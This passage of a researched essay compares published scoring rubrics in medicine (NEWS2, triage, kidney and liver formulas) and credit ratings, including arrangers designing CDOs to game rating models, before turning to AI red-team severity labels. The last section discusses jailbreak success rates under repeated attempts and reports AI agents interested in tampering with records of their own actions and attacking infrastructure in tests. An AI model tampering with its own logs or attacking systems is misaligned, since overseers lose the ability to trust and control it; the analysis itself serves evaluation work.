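The College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires staff to check Ellen at least once an hour and a nurse to tell the medical team, who must review her. Frank needs a check only every four to six hours, and a nurse decides whether to do more. Their care differs because 3 points for any single sign trigger a review, whatever the total. *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), another of the College's charts, rates Ellen's risk "low–medium" and Frank's "low".

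The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains that new confusion can be a sign of serious deterioration, especially in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the first version, from 2012, Ellen could have scored 0 because staff could count a confused patient as alert.

A doctor who heard only "3" would not know which response was right. The ESI would separate the two patients, with Ellen at level 2 and Frank probably at level 3 if the nurse expected him to need a blood test and an X-ray. But the doctor still would not know from the level alone that Ellen was confused.

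Under NEWS2, staff should also override the score and escalate care if they are worried about a patient. The points stay on the chart, so a reader can see when staff have escalated care more than the score required.

Because the College published the rule about single signs, outsiders could test it. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues applied the original version to 942,887 sets of observations from Portsmouth's hospital service and looked for deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care within 24 hours. Patients whose total of 3 came from one sign did somewhat worse than other patients with a total of 3, but the difference could have been due to chance. The single-sign patients' odds of a bad outcome were only about a quarter of those for patients with a total of 5, who get a similarly urgent response.

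The rule would have raised calls to doctors from 220 to 307 a day, while the bad outcomes caught in advance would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or almost a thousand extra calls for each extra outcome caught. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have noticed patients with one very abnormal sign and treated them sooner, which would make such signs look safer than they are. They also describe the rule as a pragmatic consensus among the doctors who designed the score. The disagreement continued after the College kept the rule in 2017, even though outsiders had identified the exact rule they disputed and measured the extra calls it would cause.

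### How far triage nurses agree

Studies of triage usually report weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a meta-analysis of triage scales for children, reports a weighted kappa of 0.747 between nurses and 0.782 between doctors, with a range of 0.671 to 0.840 across all pairings of raters. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a similar figure, 0.701, between nurses and an expert physician at a single hospital.

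These results look much better than those for the disputed CVSS metrics, but the research is weak. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, rated nine of its ten reliability studies as low quality and the other as medium. In one, 31 Australian nurses rated ten written cases, and agreement ranged from 39% at the least urgent level to 79% at the middle one. Another study, of 569 patients, found a kappa of only 0.40. This kappa was unweighted, so ratings one level apart counted as full disagreements.

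On accuracy, the ESI handbook cites studies in which staff chose the correct level only 59% of the time. The figures come from different studies with different staff, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they are consistent with nurses making some of the same mistakes.

NEWS2 leaves less room for disagreement about the total, because two nurses with the same readings must give the same points. They can still measure differently or disagree about whether a patient's confusion is new. The College requires staff to assume the confusion is new if they can't tell, whereas CVSS users had no similar rule to settle disagreements about scope.

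### Checking triage against what happened

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of ESI accuracy. It used records from 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 northern California emergency departments run by the health system Kaiser Permanente. The data included each patient's triage level, race, vital signs, medical history and later treatment.

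They first decided what counted as a mistake. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses sorted treatments into four grades of urgency. The top grade included putting a patient on a ventilator within an hour of arrival. If a patient at level 3 needed a treatment from the top two grades, the nurse had undertriaged the patient, meaning the level was not urgent enough. If a patient at level 2 or 3 used fewer than two kinds of resource, the nurse had overtriaged the patient. The team then reviewed 200 records by hand and agreed with the computer's classification in 96% of cases.

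By this standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. Most of the mistakes were cautious, with 28.9% of visits overtriaged and 3.3% undertriaged. But of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses had put only 65.9% at level 1 or 2.

Some of these "mistakes" were reasonable at the time, because the nurse had a few minutes and limited information, while the researchers knew how the visit ended. A patient with alarming chest pain who turns out to need only one test looks overtriaged. Sax and colleagues classed about a quarter of the overtriage and a third of the undertriage as "meaningful".

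Nurses undertriaged and overtriaged Black patients more often than White patients. The published counts imply undertriage rates of 4.0% for Black patients and 3.1% for White patients, and overtriage rates of 34.6% and 26.0%. After Sax and colleagues adjusted for age, vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and other factors, Black patients still had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher relative risk of overtriage than White patients. Black men had a 41% higher relative risk of undertriage than White women.

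A comparison of average triage levels could have missed much of this, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The researchers needed the outcomes to find the difference, but not the nurses' reasons. Without those reasons, however, they could not tell whether nurses had overlooked signs of danger at decision point B or misjudged the number of resources at C, and those errors might call for different training.

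In about half of the cases where a level 3 patient later needed an urgent drug from the second grade, the drug was concentrated glucose, which doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Based on these outcomes, Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such patients at triage.

Their standard also has a weakness, because it measures how sick patients were partly by how much care they received. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, some correctly triaged Black patients will look overtriaged. If doctors also give them fewer urgent treatments, the data will miss some undertriage. The racial gap in undertriage could therefore be larger than it looks, and the gap in overtriage smaller.

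Version 5 of the handbook, from 2023, covers racial, age and gender bias and cites earlier research in which Black patients at US veterans' hospitals received less urgent triage levels than White patients. Nurses are supposed to examine their own biases, but it is hard to verify whether they do. A record of the nurse's answer at each decision point would let a hospital see where the differences arise.

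### The race term in kidney estimates

Measuring directly how well someone's kidneys filter blood is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests that they are failing. The estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) and is given in millilitres a minute for a standard body size.

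For more than twenty years, the usual formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same blood test. The MDRD equation, first published in 1999, multiplied the result by 1.212 in its later standard form. Its successor, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, used 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

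For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the first three terms give an eGFR of 141 × 0.187 × 0.704, or about 18.6. If he is Black, the last term raises it to 21.5. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. With this blood test, a White man could start building up time at once, but a Black man could not start until his kidneys got worse.

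People could find the race term without patient records because it was printed in the formula, and many laboratories reported two results side by side, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) reviewed race adjustments in medicine. In September 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a formula without race, 22 years after the term first appeared in print.

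The delay was possible because people who saw the race term disagreed about what it meant. The formula's designers had included it to make the estimates more accurate, since Black participants in their studies had higher average creatinine at the same measured kidney function. Critics replied that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for muscle or any other physical trait. Both sides could see the term in the formula, but they could not determine from the formula alone whether the estimates were wrong.

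That took direct measurements of kidney function, which *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared with the estimates from several formulas. The 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points. Deleting the race term would have underestimated it by 7.1. The paper's new equation underestimates it by 3.6 points and overestimates other participants' by 3.9. For the man in the example, it gives 19.7 whatever his race.

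The new formula still has errors, but in the other direction. Its supporters can argue that a modest error is better than treating patients differently by race, and that an underestimate brings a Black patient to the waiting list sooner. Anyone can inspect and dispute that value judgement because the formula and the size of its errors are public.

Because the formula was public, hospitals could also restore waiting time that patients had lost. From January 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, required hospitals to look for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race term. Hospitals could take an old creatinine result, recalculate the eGFR and apply for the lost time. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had received credit for an average of about two years of waiting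 time. If the formula had been secret, hospitals would have needed its owner's help to work out who had lost time and how much.

### Women and the MELD score

The US liver waiting list had a bias that readers could not detect from the formula alone. Since 2002, the OPTN has ranked most adults by their Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which predicts the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Scores run from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores get priority. The formula used only laboratory results, not sex.

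One of those results was creatinine. Women tend to have less muscle than men, so a woman with equally poor kidney function usually has less creatinine in her blood and used to get a lower score. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the OPTN's board, cites research that put the shortfall at 1 to 2.4 points. A 2007 study had already used the words "A Systematic Bias" in its title. The OPTN's correction, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023:

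MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. In an invented example, a man and a woman both have bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5, sodium of 137 and albumin of 3.5. The sodium and albumin terms are then zero, and the other terms, apart from creatinine and sex, add up to 14.70. The man's creatinine is 1.5, which adds 4.52 for a total of 19.21. The woman's kidneys work just as poorly, but her creatinine is 1.3, which adds 2.92 for a total of 17.62. These scores round to 19 for him and 18 for her. The extra 1.33 points for women raise her total to 18.95, which also rounds to 19.

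The OPTN also lowered the score's cap on creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0, which reduced the maximum points for it from 13 to 12.

Creatinine depends on muscle as well as kidneys. To deal with this problem, kidney specialists removed a demographic term from their equation, while liver specialists added one to MELD. A reader who looked for bias by checking the earlier formulas for race or sex would have found it in the kidney equation but missed it in MELD.

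The sex term is also a blunt correction. It gives 1.33 points to muscular women who may not need them and none to frail men. Cafarella explains that adjusting for muscle would have been more direct, but that hospitals have no objective, widely available measure of it. The designers also considered height, but found that it overlapped heavily with sex, which had a larger and more consistent effect.

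Plasencia (2025), in *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*, compared the first year of the new score with the year before:

| Per 100 patient-years of waiting | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths, or removals because the patient was too sick | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |

Women had been less likely than men to get a transplant. After the change, their rate was slightly higher, though the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. But women still died or became too sick for surgery more often than men. Transplants rose for men too, so something besides the new score also contributed to the increase.

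Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, concluded that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the survival gap between women and men. In their data, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the waiting list before the change, compared with 92.3% of women and 92.8% of men afterwards. The gap shrank from about 1 percentage point to half a point, but they found no significant improvement. "Failed" may be too strong for a policy with such a short record, although the gap clearly remained.

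Part of the explanation is body size, which the formula doesn't include. A small patient can't use a large liver, and women are on average shorter than men. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (2025) followed 60,159 candidates and found that women's gains relative to men's faded over time. When the analysis adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between the sexes disappeared. Surgeons match the size of the organ to the patient after MELD has ranked the candidates, so someone who examined every term in the formula would not find this problem, which shows up only in the outcomes.

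The published formula made the creatinine problem easier to trace and correct, but the correction came 16 years after the 2007 study. The OPTN eventually published its reasons for each choice, invited public comments and reported the results, including the one that had not improved.

### Two proprietary algorithms

Hospitals also use ratings whose formulas the public can't see. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US medical records company Epic, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model without relying on its formula. They used its scores and the medical records from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

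When a patient who developed sepsis was paired at random with one who did not, Epic's sepsis model had given the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time. A model that worked well would do so nearly always, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

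So researchers could tell from scores and outcomes that the model performed badly at this hospital, but not why, or which inputs Epic should change. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. It also said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the formula, but other researchers could not check it or suggest a correction as they had for MELD. Wong and colleagues tested accuracy, not bias, but a team with the same data could compare error rates across groups of patients, as Sax and colleagues did with triage nurses.

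In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. They had the algorithm's scores and inputs, the patients' later health and costs and, crucially, the quantity the algorithm was built to predict. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

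Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses depend on how often someone sees a doctor, but laboratory results and other measurements, such as blood sugar and blood pressure, showed the same pattern. If the algorithm had ranked equally sick patients equally, 46.5% of the patients it enrolled automatically would have been Black, up from 17.7%.

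The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

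The team could have found the racial gap from the scores and health records alone, but they needed the other information to explain it. A list of inputs without the prediction target might even have misled readers by reassuring them that race was not an input. One sentence stating that the score predicts cost would have been more useful, because a reader who knew that some groups get less care than they need could have guessed the problem.

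Once the researchers knew the cause, they could try a remedy. They contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the gap in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tested a version of the algorithm that predicted a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone. It reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%.

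## Credit ratings

Credit ratings offer better evidence than medicine does about what happens when the people who want a good rating know the rubric. A bank can redesign a bond to get a better credit rating, whereas a patient can do little to get a better triage score. The seller of a bond usually also chooses and pays the agency that rates it.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The three best-known agencies are Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. S&P's scale runs from AAA (the safest) through AA, A, BBB and lower grades to D (default), with plus and minus signs for the steps in between. Investors often set a minimum rating for the bonds they buy. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) cites a survey of 200 pension sponsors and investment managers in which 75% did so.

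### How an agency reaches a rating

A credit rating agency publishes a methodology that describes the factors it considers. For a government, these include economic growth, public debt and the strength of institutions. Analysts score the factors on a scorecard or feed them into a model to produce an initial rating. A committee then votes on the final rating and can override the initial one. Zero Carbon Analytics (2024) points out that the public has a limited understanding of how committees make these judgements, and that agencies may use factors that are not on the public scorecard.

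The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the agencies. *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017), a decision by one of its administrative judges, describes how S&P rates bonds backed by commercial mortgages. An analyst writes an internal paper for the rating committee. The paper should list the model's main assumptions and explain any material difference between the model's rating and the final one. Investors don't see this paper, but S&P publishes a report for them with its preliminary ratings and reasoning. The report doesn't include the details of S&P's models.

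### Designing a security to pass

Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of the agencies' work was on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes losses first. If the top tranche of a $100 million pool is $70 million, its investors lose money only after the pool has lost $30 million, so the tranche can be much safer than the loans behind it.

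The agency had to decide how large the top tranche could be and still qualify for an AAA rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz describe S&P's two-step method. S&P's model first simulated defaults in the pool to find a default rate that the pool was no more likely to exceed than an AAA company was to default. For a typical pool in their sample, this rate was 41% of the loans, with at most a 0.14% chance that more would default over seven years. The arranger, usually a bank, then simulated the pool's cash flows to show that investors in the tranche would still be paid in full if that many loans defaulted.

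S&P gave arrangers its software for free, so they could largely work out a deal's rating before the rating committee met. One of the outputs, "excess collateral", showed the most collateral an arranger could remove from the pool and still pass. An arranger could then adjust the deal until no excess remained.

Judging by the finished deals, many arrangers seem to have done something like this. Benmelech and Dlugosz collected data on 531 CDOs backed by company loans. The average loan was rated about B+, well below investment grade, but 71% of the securities by value were rated AAA. The deals were also very similar. In half of them, the AAA share was between 68% and 75%, and 63% of the deals used one of four combinations of ratings.

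Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that arrangers worked from a template that got the highest rating at the lowest cost, but they say they are speculating. Investors may instead have preferred standard deals because they are easier to compare. CDOs backed by company loans had also held up much better by early 2009 than those backed by mortgages. The evidence shows that arrangers could aim for the AAA cutoff, but not that aiming for it made these deals fail.

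But aiming for the line could do harm. S&P's model estimated a loan's chance of default from its type, rating and maturity. Two B-rated loans of the same type and maturity therefore got the same estimated chance of default, even if one was riskier. An arranger had a reason to buy the riskier one, because it would probably pay more interest. Leaked test questions inflate AI models' scores in a similar way.

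The model's numbers were also more precise than the evidence behind them. A 0.14% chance is about one in 700, and S&P estimated such chances from company records that began in 1981. The odds of extreme losses depend heavily on how often loans default together, which is hard to know. In December 2005, S&P cut its assumed correlation between companies in the same industry from 0.30 to 0.15 and raised the correlation between industries from zero to 0.05. Someone who saw only "0.14%" could not have known that the assumptions behind it could change so much.

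Keeping the model secret would have made it harder to game, although arrangers could still have learned a lot by submitting one deal after another. A bigger problem was that a public rubric helps sellers more than buyers when its inputs are private. Arrangers knew the rubric and the contents of the pool, while many investors had little reliable information about a deal before it closed.

### Measuring the overrides

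Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data from one of the three big rating agencies, which they don't name. They compared the agency's ratings of 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 with the output of its own model. For each CDO, they took the share that the agency rated AAA and subtracted the share that the model supported.

On average, the agency rated 75.5% of a deal AAA, while the model supported 63.4%, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. The agency's AAA share was higher than the model's in 84% of deals. The agencies said they also considered factors such as the manager's experience and any insurance, but these explained almost none of the gap. The model's result explained about half of it. In the fifth of deals with the worst model results, the model supported 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 points, bringing the AAA share to 69.4%. In the best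 fifth, the AAA share was 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. Deals with very different model results therefore looked fairly similar to investors.

One would expect this if the agency had worked backwards from a normal-looking AAA share. But the extra AAA wasn't necessarily an override. A tranche also had to pass the arranger's cash-flow simulation, which allowed for money recovered from defaulted loans, so it could be larger than the first model implied and still pass the simulation.

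Griffin and Tang used 408 deals to check whether the cash-flow test justified the extra AAA. They reasoned that if it did, the deals that passed the test most easily should have received the most extra AAA, but they found the opposite. This isn't conclusive, because making a tranche larger also makes it harder for that tranche to pass the test.

The later downgrades are better evidence. AAA tranches with larger adjustments were more likely to lose their rating by July 2009, even among deals of the same type and year. If the committee had been correcting the model with good information, those tranches should have done no worse than others. The final version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports the same pattern.

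The agency published the highest chance of default it would accept for each rating, but Griffin and Tang found that until the end of March 2007, only about 1% of the AAA tranches met the published AAA standard. About 92% met only the AA standard. From around April, most new deals met the published standard, but the agency continued to use the looser one when it reviewed old deals. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none. They estimate that the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard.

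The agencies sold data services on CDOs to professional investors, so some of those investors could probably have found these gaps before the crash. But the agencies did not report the difference between the model and the rating separately. Griffin and Tang could not find an industry term for it, so they called it the "adjustment".

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares two agencies that rated the same CDOs. S&P and Moody's often disagreed considerably about how likely the loans were to default together, and even about the loans' quality, but they typically gave AAA ratings to tranches of identical size. An agency also tended to exceed the AAA size its own model supported by more when its competitor had made more lenient assumptions. Ana and Ben, the invented assessors who both chose "Medium" for opposite reasons, could have agreed by coincidence, but two agencies that do this across many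 deals, while competing for the same customers, are probably aiming for a particular rating.

### What US law now requires

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC adopted Rule 17g-7 in January 2011 to carry out part of the act, and in 2014 it added a form that agencies must publish with their ratings. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, lists what the form must contain, including:

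- the version of the methodology that the agency used, and its main assumptions;
- the quality of the data, and any limits on it;
- who paid for the rating;
- what could change the rating, and by how much;
- the expected probability of default, and the expected loss if it happens;
- the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong, with examples of the effect of each.

Someone responsible for the rating must also sign a statement that no other business activity influenced it.

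The item on five assumptions is close to what Reed and colleagues wanted from AI developers, which was a description of the results that would have changed the conclusion. But the list doesn't require an agency to publish its scorecard results, the rating its model produced or the committee's vote. A separate rule makes agencies record why a final rating differs materially from the model's, but doesn't make them publish the record. The law therefore gives the public the rubric and some of the reasons for a rating, but gives only the regulator access to the records of overrides.

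It is hard to say how useful the forms have been, because there seems to be no good study of whether investors read them or whether they have improved ratings. An agency could probably fill in much of the form with standard wording. The rule's other main requirement, that agencies publish the history of their ratings, looks more useful because it lets anyone count how often borrowers with a given rating defaulted. The history must be free, machine-readable, and published within a year if the borrower paid for the rating and within two years otherwise. The form, though not the history, is optional for a foreign borrower whose securities are sold only outside the United States.

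### The method S&P published and the one it used

In 2009, S&P published its method for rating bonds backed by large pools of commercial mortgages. An important component was the debt service coverage ratio, a building's yearly income after costs divided by the yearly payments on its loan:

coverage ratio = net income / (loan balance × loan constant)

The loan constant is the share of the loan that the borrower pays each year in interest and principal. S&P published its own constants, such as 8.25% for offices. These were usually higher than the actual constants, so that the model would test whether a building could withstand worse conditions. S&P did not clearly state in its methodology how it used its constants, but it did in its reports on particular deals.

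In late 2010, the group that rated these bonds began to use the average of the real constant and the published one. In an invented example, an office building earns $8 million a year and has a loan of $100 million with a real constant of 6%:

| Loan constant | Yearly payment | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 8.25% | $8.25 million | 0.97 |
| Average, 7.125% | $7.125 million | 1.12 |
| Real, 6% | $6 million | 1.33 |

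S&P's model predicted a default if the ratio was below 1 and the building was worth less than the loan. If this building is worth less than its loan, the model predicts a default with the published constant but not with the average. When the model predicted fewer defaults, an issuer could sell more AAA bonds.

The change may have been reasonable, but S&P didn't tell investors about it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2015), which sets out the enforcement staff's allegations against the group's manager, describes reports that each contained more than 40 coverage ratios calculated with the published constants. On at least four deals, the group gave the issuers the ratios it had actually used.

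In one deal from July 2011, the AAA bonds had a cushion of 14.5%, meaning that the pool could lose 14.5% of its value before those bonds lost anything. The published method would have required about 20%. On a $100 million pool, the smaller cushion allows $85.5 million of AAA bonds instead of about $80 million. Several potential investors asked why the cushion was so small. S&P's senior managers looked into it, discovered the new constants and withdrew the preliminary ratings of two deals.

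In January 2015, S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to the SEC (2015) and $19 million to New York and Massachusetts, and to stop rating this kind of bond for a year. The payments also covered other misconduct. In 2012, S&P had published a study meant to show that bonds rated under its new criteria could survive another Great Depression. The SEC called the study false and misleading, and reported that its original author had complained that it was becoming a "sales pitch". S&P retracted the study without admitting the SEC's findings. The SEC also found that S&P had failed to keep the required records of why its ratings differed from its models.

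In the case against the manager, Barbara Duka, the SEC's staff alleged that she had loosened the method to win business. In 2017, the judge found no evidence of a commercial motive and accepted that Duka thought the change was justified, but found that she had negligently failed to make sure investors knew about it. The penalty was $7,500. After a Supreme Court ruling on the SEC's judges, the SEC sent the case to a new judge and later issued another order with sanctions, its *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order*.

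This is a much stronger example of accountability than any of the AI disputes so far. Outsiders questioned a published number, the rater withdrew two ratings, and a regulator penalized it. The published method mattered because the SEC could compare S&P's conduct with it. Investors could see that the cushion was thin, but they could not have proved the case themselves, because only people with access to S&P's internal records could show that the 40 ratios in each report had nothing to do with the rating.

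### The $2 trillion error

S&P faced a more public challenge in August 2011, when it was about to lower the United States' rating from AAA to AA+. On the afternoon of Friday 5 August, it gave the Treasury an advance copy of its report, and officials there found a mistake within hours.

Congress had just passed a law that would reduce deficits by about $2.1 trillion over ten years relative to one forecast, but S&P applied the saving to a different forecast, in which government spending grew in line with the economy. Bellows (2011), a Treasury official, wrote that this overstated future deficits by $2 trillion. The error equaled eight percent of projected US GDP in 2021, according to the International Business Times' *S&P's 'Credibility and Integrity' Questioned*.

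S&P corrected its figures and downgraded the country the same evening. Bellows accused it of changing its main reason from an economic one to a political one after the economic one had collapsed. John Chambers, who led S&P's ratings of governments, replied that the agency had looked mainly at debt five years ahead, where the correction made only a small difference, rather than ten, according to the Inquirer's *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade*.

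Bellows's accusation is plausible, since S&P replaced its main reason in an afternoon, which looks as if it had already decided on the rating. But S&P had another reason that the correction didn't affect. It had wanted about $4 trillion in savings, and the new law delivered little more than half of that. A conclusion can still hold after one argument for it fails if other arguments support it, just as METR could agree with Anthropic's rating after finding the case for it weak.

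If S&P had written down beforehand what level of debt would have kept the rating at AAA, the Treasury could have compared the corrected figure with it. The two sides agreed on the arithmetic within a day because they had access to the calculation, but without a threshold they could not agree on whether the error mattered to the rating.

### Are African ratings biased?

African governments have complained for years that the agencies rate them too harshly and so raise their borrowing costs. *Credit Rating Agencies in an African Context* (2026), from the South African research institute SAIIA, argues that the current system "perpetuates a bias against developing countries".

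S&P replies that its rubric is public. Its head of sovereign ratings told a reporter that "our criteria, our methodology, has been public for decades now", according to Africa Confidential's *Ratings giant hits back at African bias claims*. Another S&P executive acknowledged in the Sunday Times (2025) that African governments and institutions saw its methodologies as "a black box". These descriptions can both be fair, because someone can read the whole methodology and still not know how a committee applied it to Ghana. Nigeria's finance minister made a similar complaint to Reuters, that the agencies may not apply their methods consistently.

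Researchers have tried to test for bias by splitting each rating into two parts:

rating = rating predicted from economic data + remainder

*Lowering the Cost of Borrowing in Africa* (2023), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), compares the three agencies' ratings of African countries with those of an algorithm based mostly on economic fundamentals. It reports significant differences but calls them "non-systematic" and "not necessarily driven by bias". UNDP's full study, *Reducing the Cost of Finance for Africa* (2023), attributes the differences to idiosyncrasies in the agencies' approach. Brookings, a US think tank, describes ratings that are sometimes too high, sometimes too low and often contradictory for the same country.

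These differences could still be expensive. Brookings cites a UNDP estimate that puts the cost to African countries at more than $24 billion in extra interest and $46 billion in lost lending. Chebet (2024), in *How African countries lose out in subjective credit ratings*, puts the total at about $74.5 billion. But attributing the whole sum to subjectivity assumes that the algorithm was right whenever it disagreed with an agency.

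When an agency rates a country lower than a formula predicts, the gap may reflect bias or anything else the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula uses growth, debt and inflation to give two countries 12 points out of 20, and an agency gives the first country 12 and the second 9. The missing 3 points might reflect prejudice, a disputed election, or a large loan due next month. An analyst may also have made a mistake, or may never have visited the country, which Brookings says is common.

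A remainder of zero would not prove fairness either. If researchers build the formula from the agencies' past ratings, it will copy any consistent bias in them. For example, if agencies have always rated poor countries too low, the formula will lower ratings for low income, and the bias will be in the part of the rating that looks justified instead of in the remainder. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar flaw.

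Fitch argues the opposite. Its head of sovereign ratings for the region told Reuters that "it's not the ratings that are unusually distributed", and that African leaders wrongly assume all regions have similar risks. Low average ratings are weak evidence of bias, just as a high average triage level wouldn't show that a nurse exaggerates. Reuters' *How Africa's 'ticket' to prosperity fuelled a debt bomb* also reports that officials from four countries gave no evidence of bias when asked. This doesn't show that the agencies are unbiased, because the best evidence would come from inside their committees.

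One way to look for it is to repeat Griffin and Tang's comparison for governments, taking the agency's own scorecard result for each country and measuring how far the committee moved it. If committees marked African countries down more often than other countries with the same scorecard result, the agencies would have to explain why. They might have a good reason, but the argument would then be about particular judgements rather than an outsider's formula.

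Outcomes would be a better test, as they were for triage. If African governments defaulted less often than others with the same rating, their ratings would have been too low. But governments rarely default, so a fair comparison could take decades. The ratings may also affect the result, because a country with an unfairly low rating pays more interest, which makes it more likely to default, and a default would make the rating look right.

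## Severity labels for AI red-team findings and incidents

Severity labels for AI failures are mostly too new to compare with later outcomes, as investors can eventually compare credit ratings with defaults. Readers therefore have to judge a label by how someone chose it. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate ("2% of attempts succeeded") or use a phrase such as "no critical findings". People who report AI incidents use words such as "serious" and "critical", sometimes because the word triggers a legal duty.

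### What a success rate leaves out

The success rate for a single attempt can mislead readers about an attacker who is able to try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − 0.98^n

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. A developer could truthfully report a 2% success rate for a model that a patient attacker would usually get past.

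The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. Suppose testers make 100 different harmful requests, once each, and two succeed. Each request may have a 2% chance of succeeding every time it is made, so an attacker who keeps repeating one will probably succeed eventually. Or those two requests may always work and the other 98 never, so repeating a failed request won't help the attacker, and the developer has two specific gaps to close. Readers can't tell which is true unless the testers repeated their requests and reported the results.

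"No critical findings" has the same weakness. If testers make 100 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The finding also depends on the testers' skill, how long they had, and what they call critical. If a team counts only complete instructions for a weapon as critical, it could find a partial answer that saves an expert weeks of work and still report no critical findings.

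Results also depend on which safeguards were active. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compared several models in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of chemistry knowledge. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The developers' own reports were hard to compare because Anthropic had published results without safeguards, Google had published them with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and only OpenAI had published both, for o1.

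OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during one test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The same model could therefore receive an alarming or a reassuring rating, depending on a setting that the label doesn't mention.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a success. For example, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face break-in, METR used a language model to search for AI agents that had shown an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents had done so. Earlier searches put the figure at around 50%, using looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of cheating.

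### Audit cards and flaw reports

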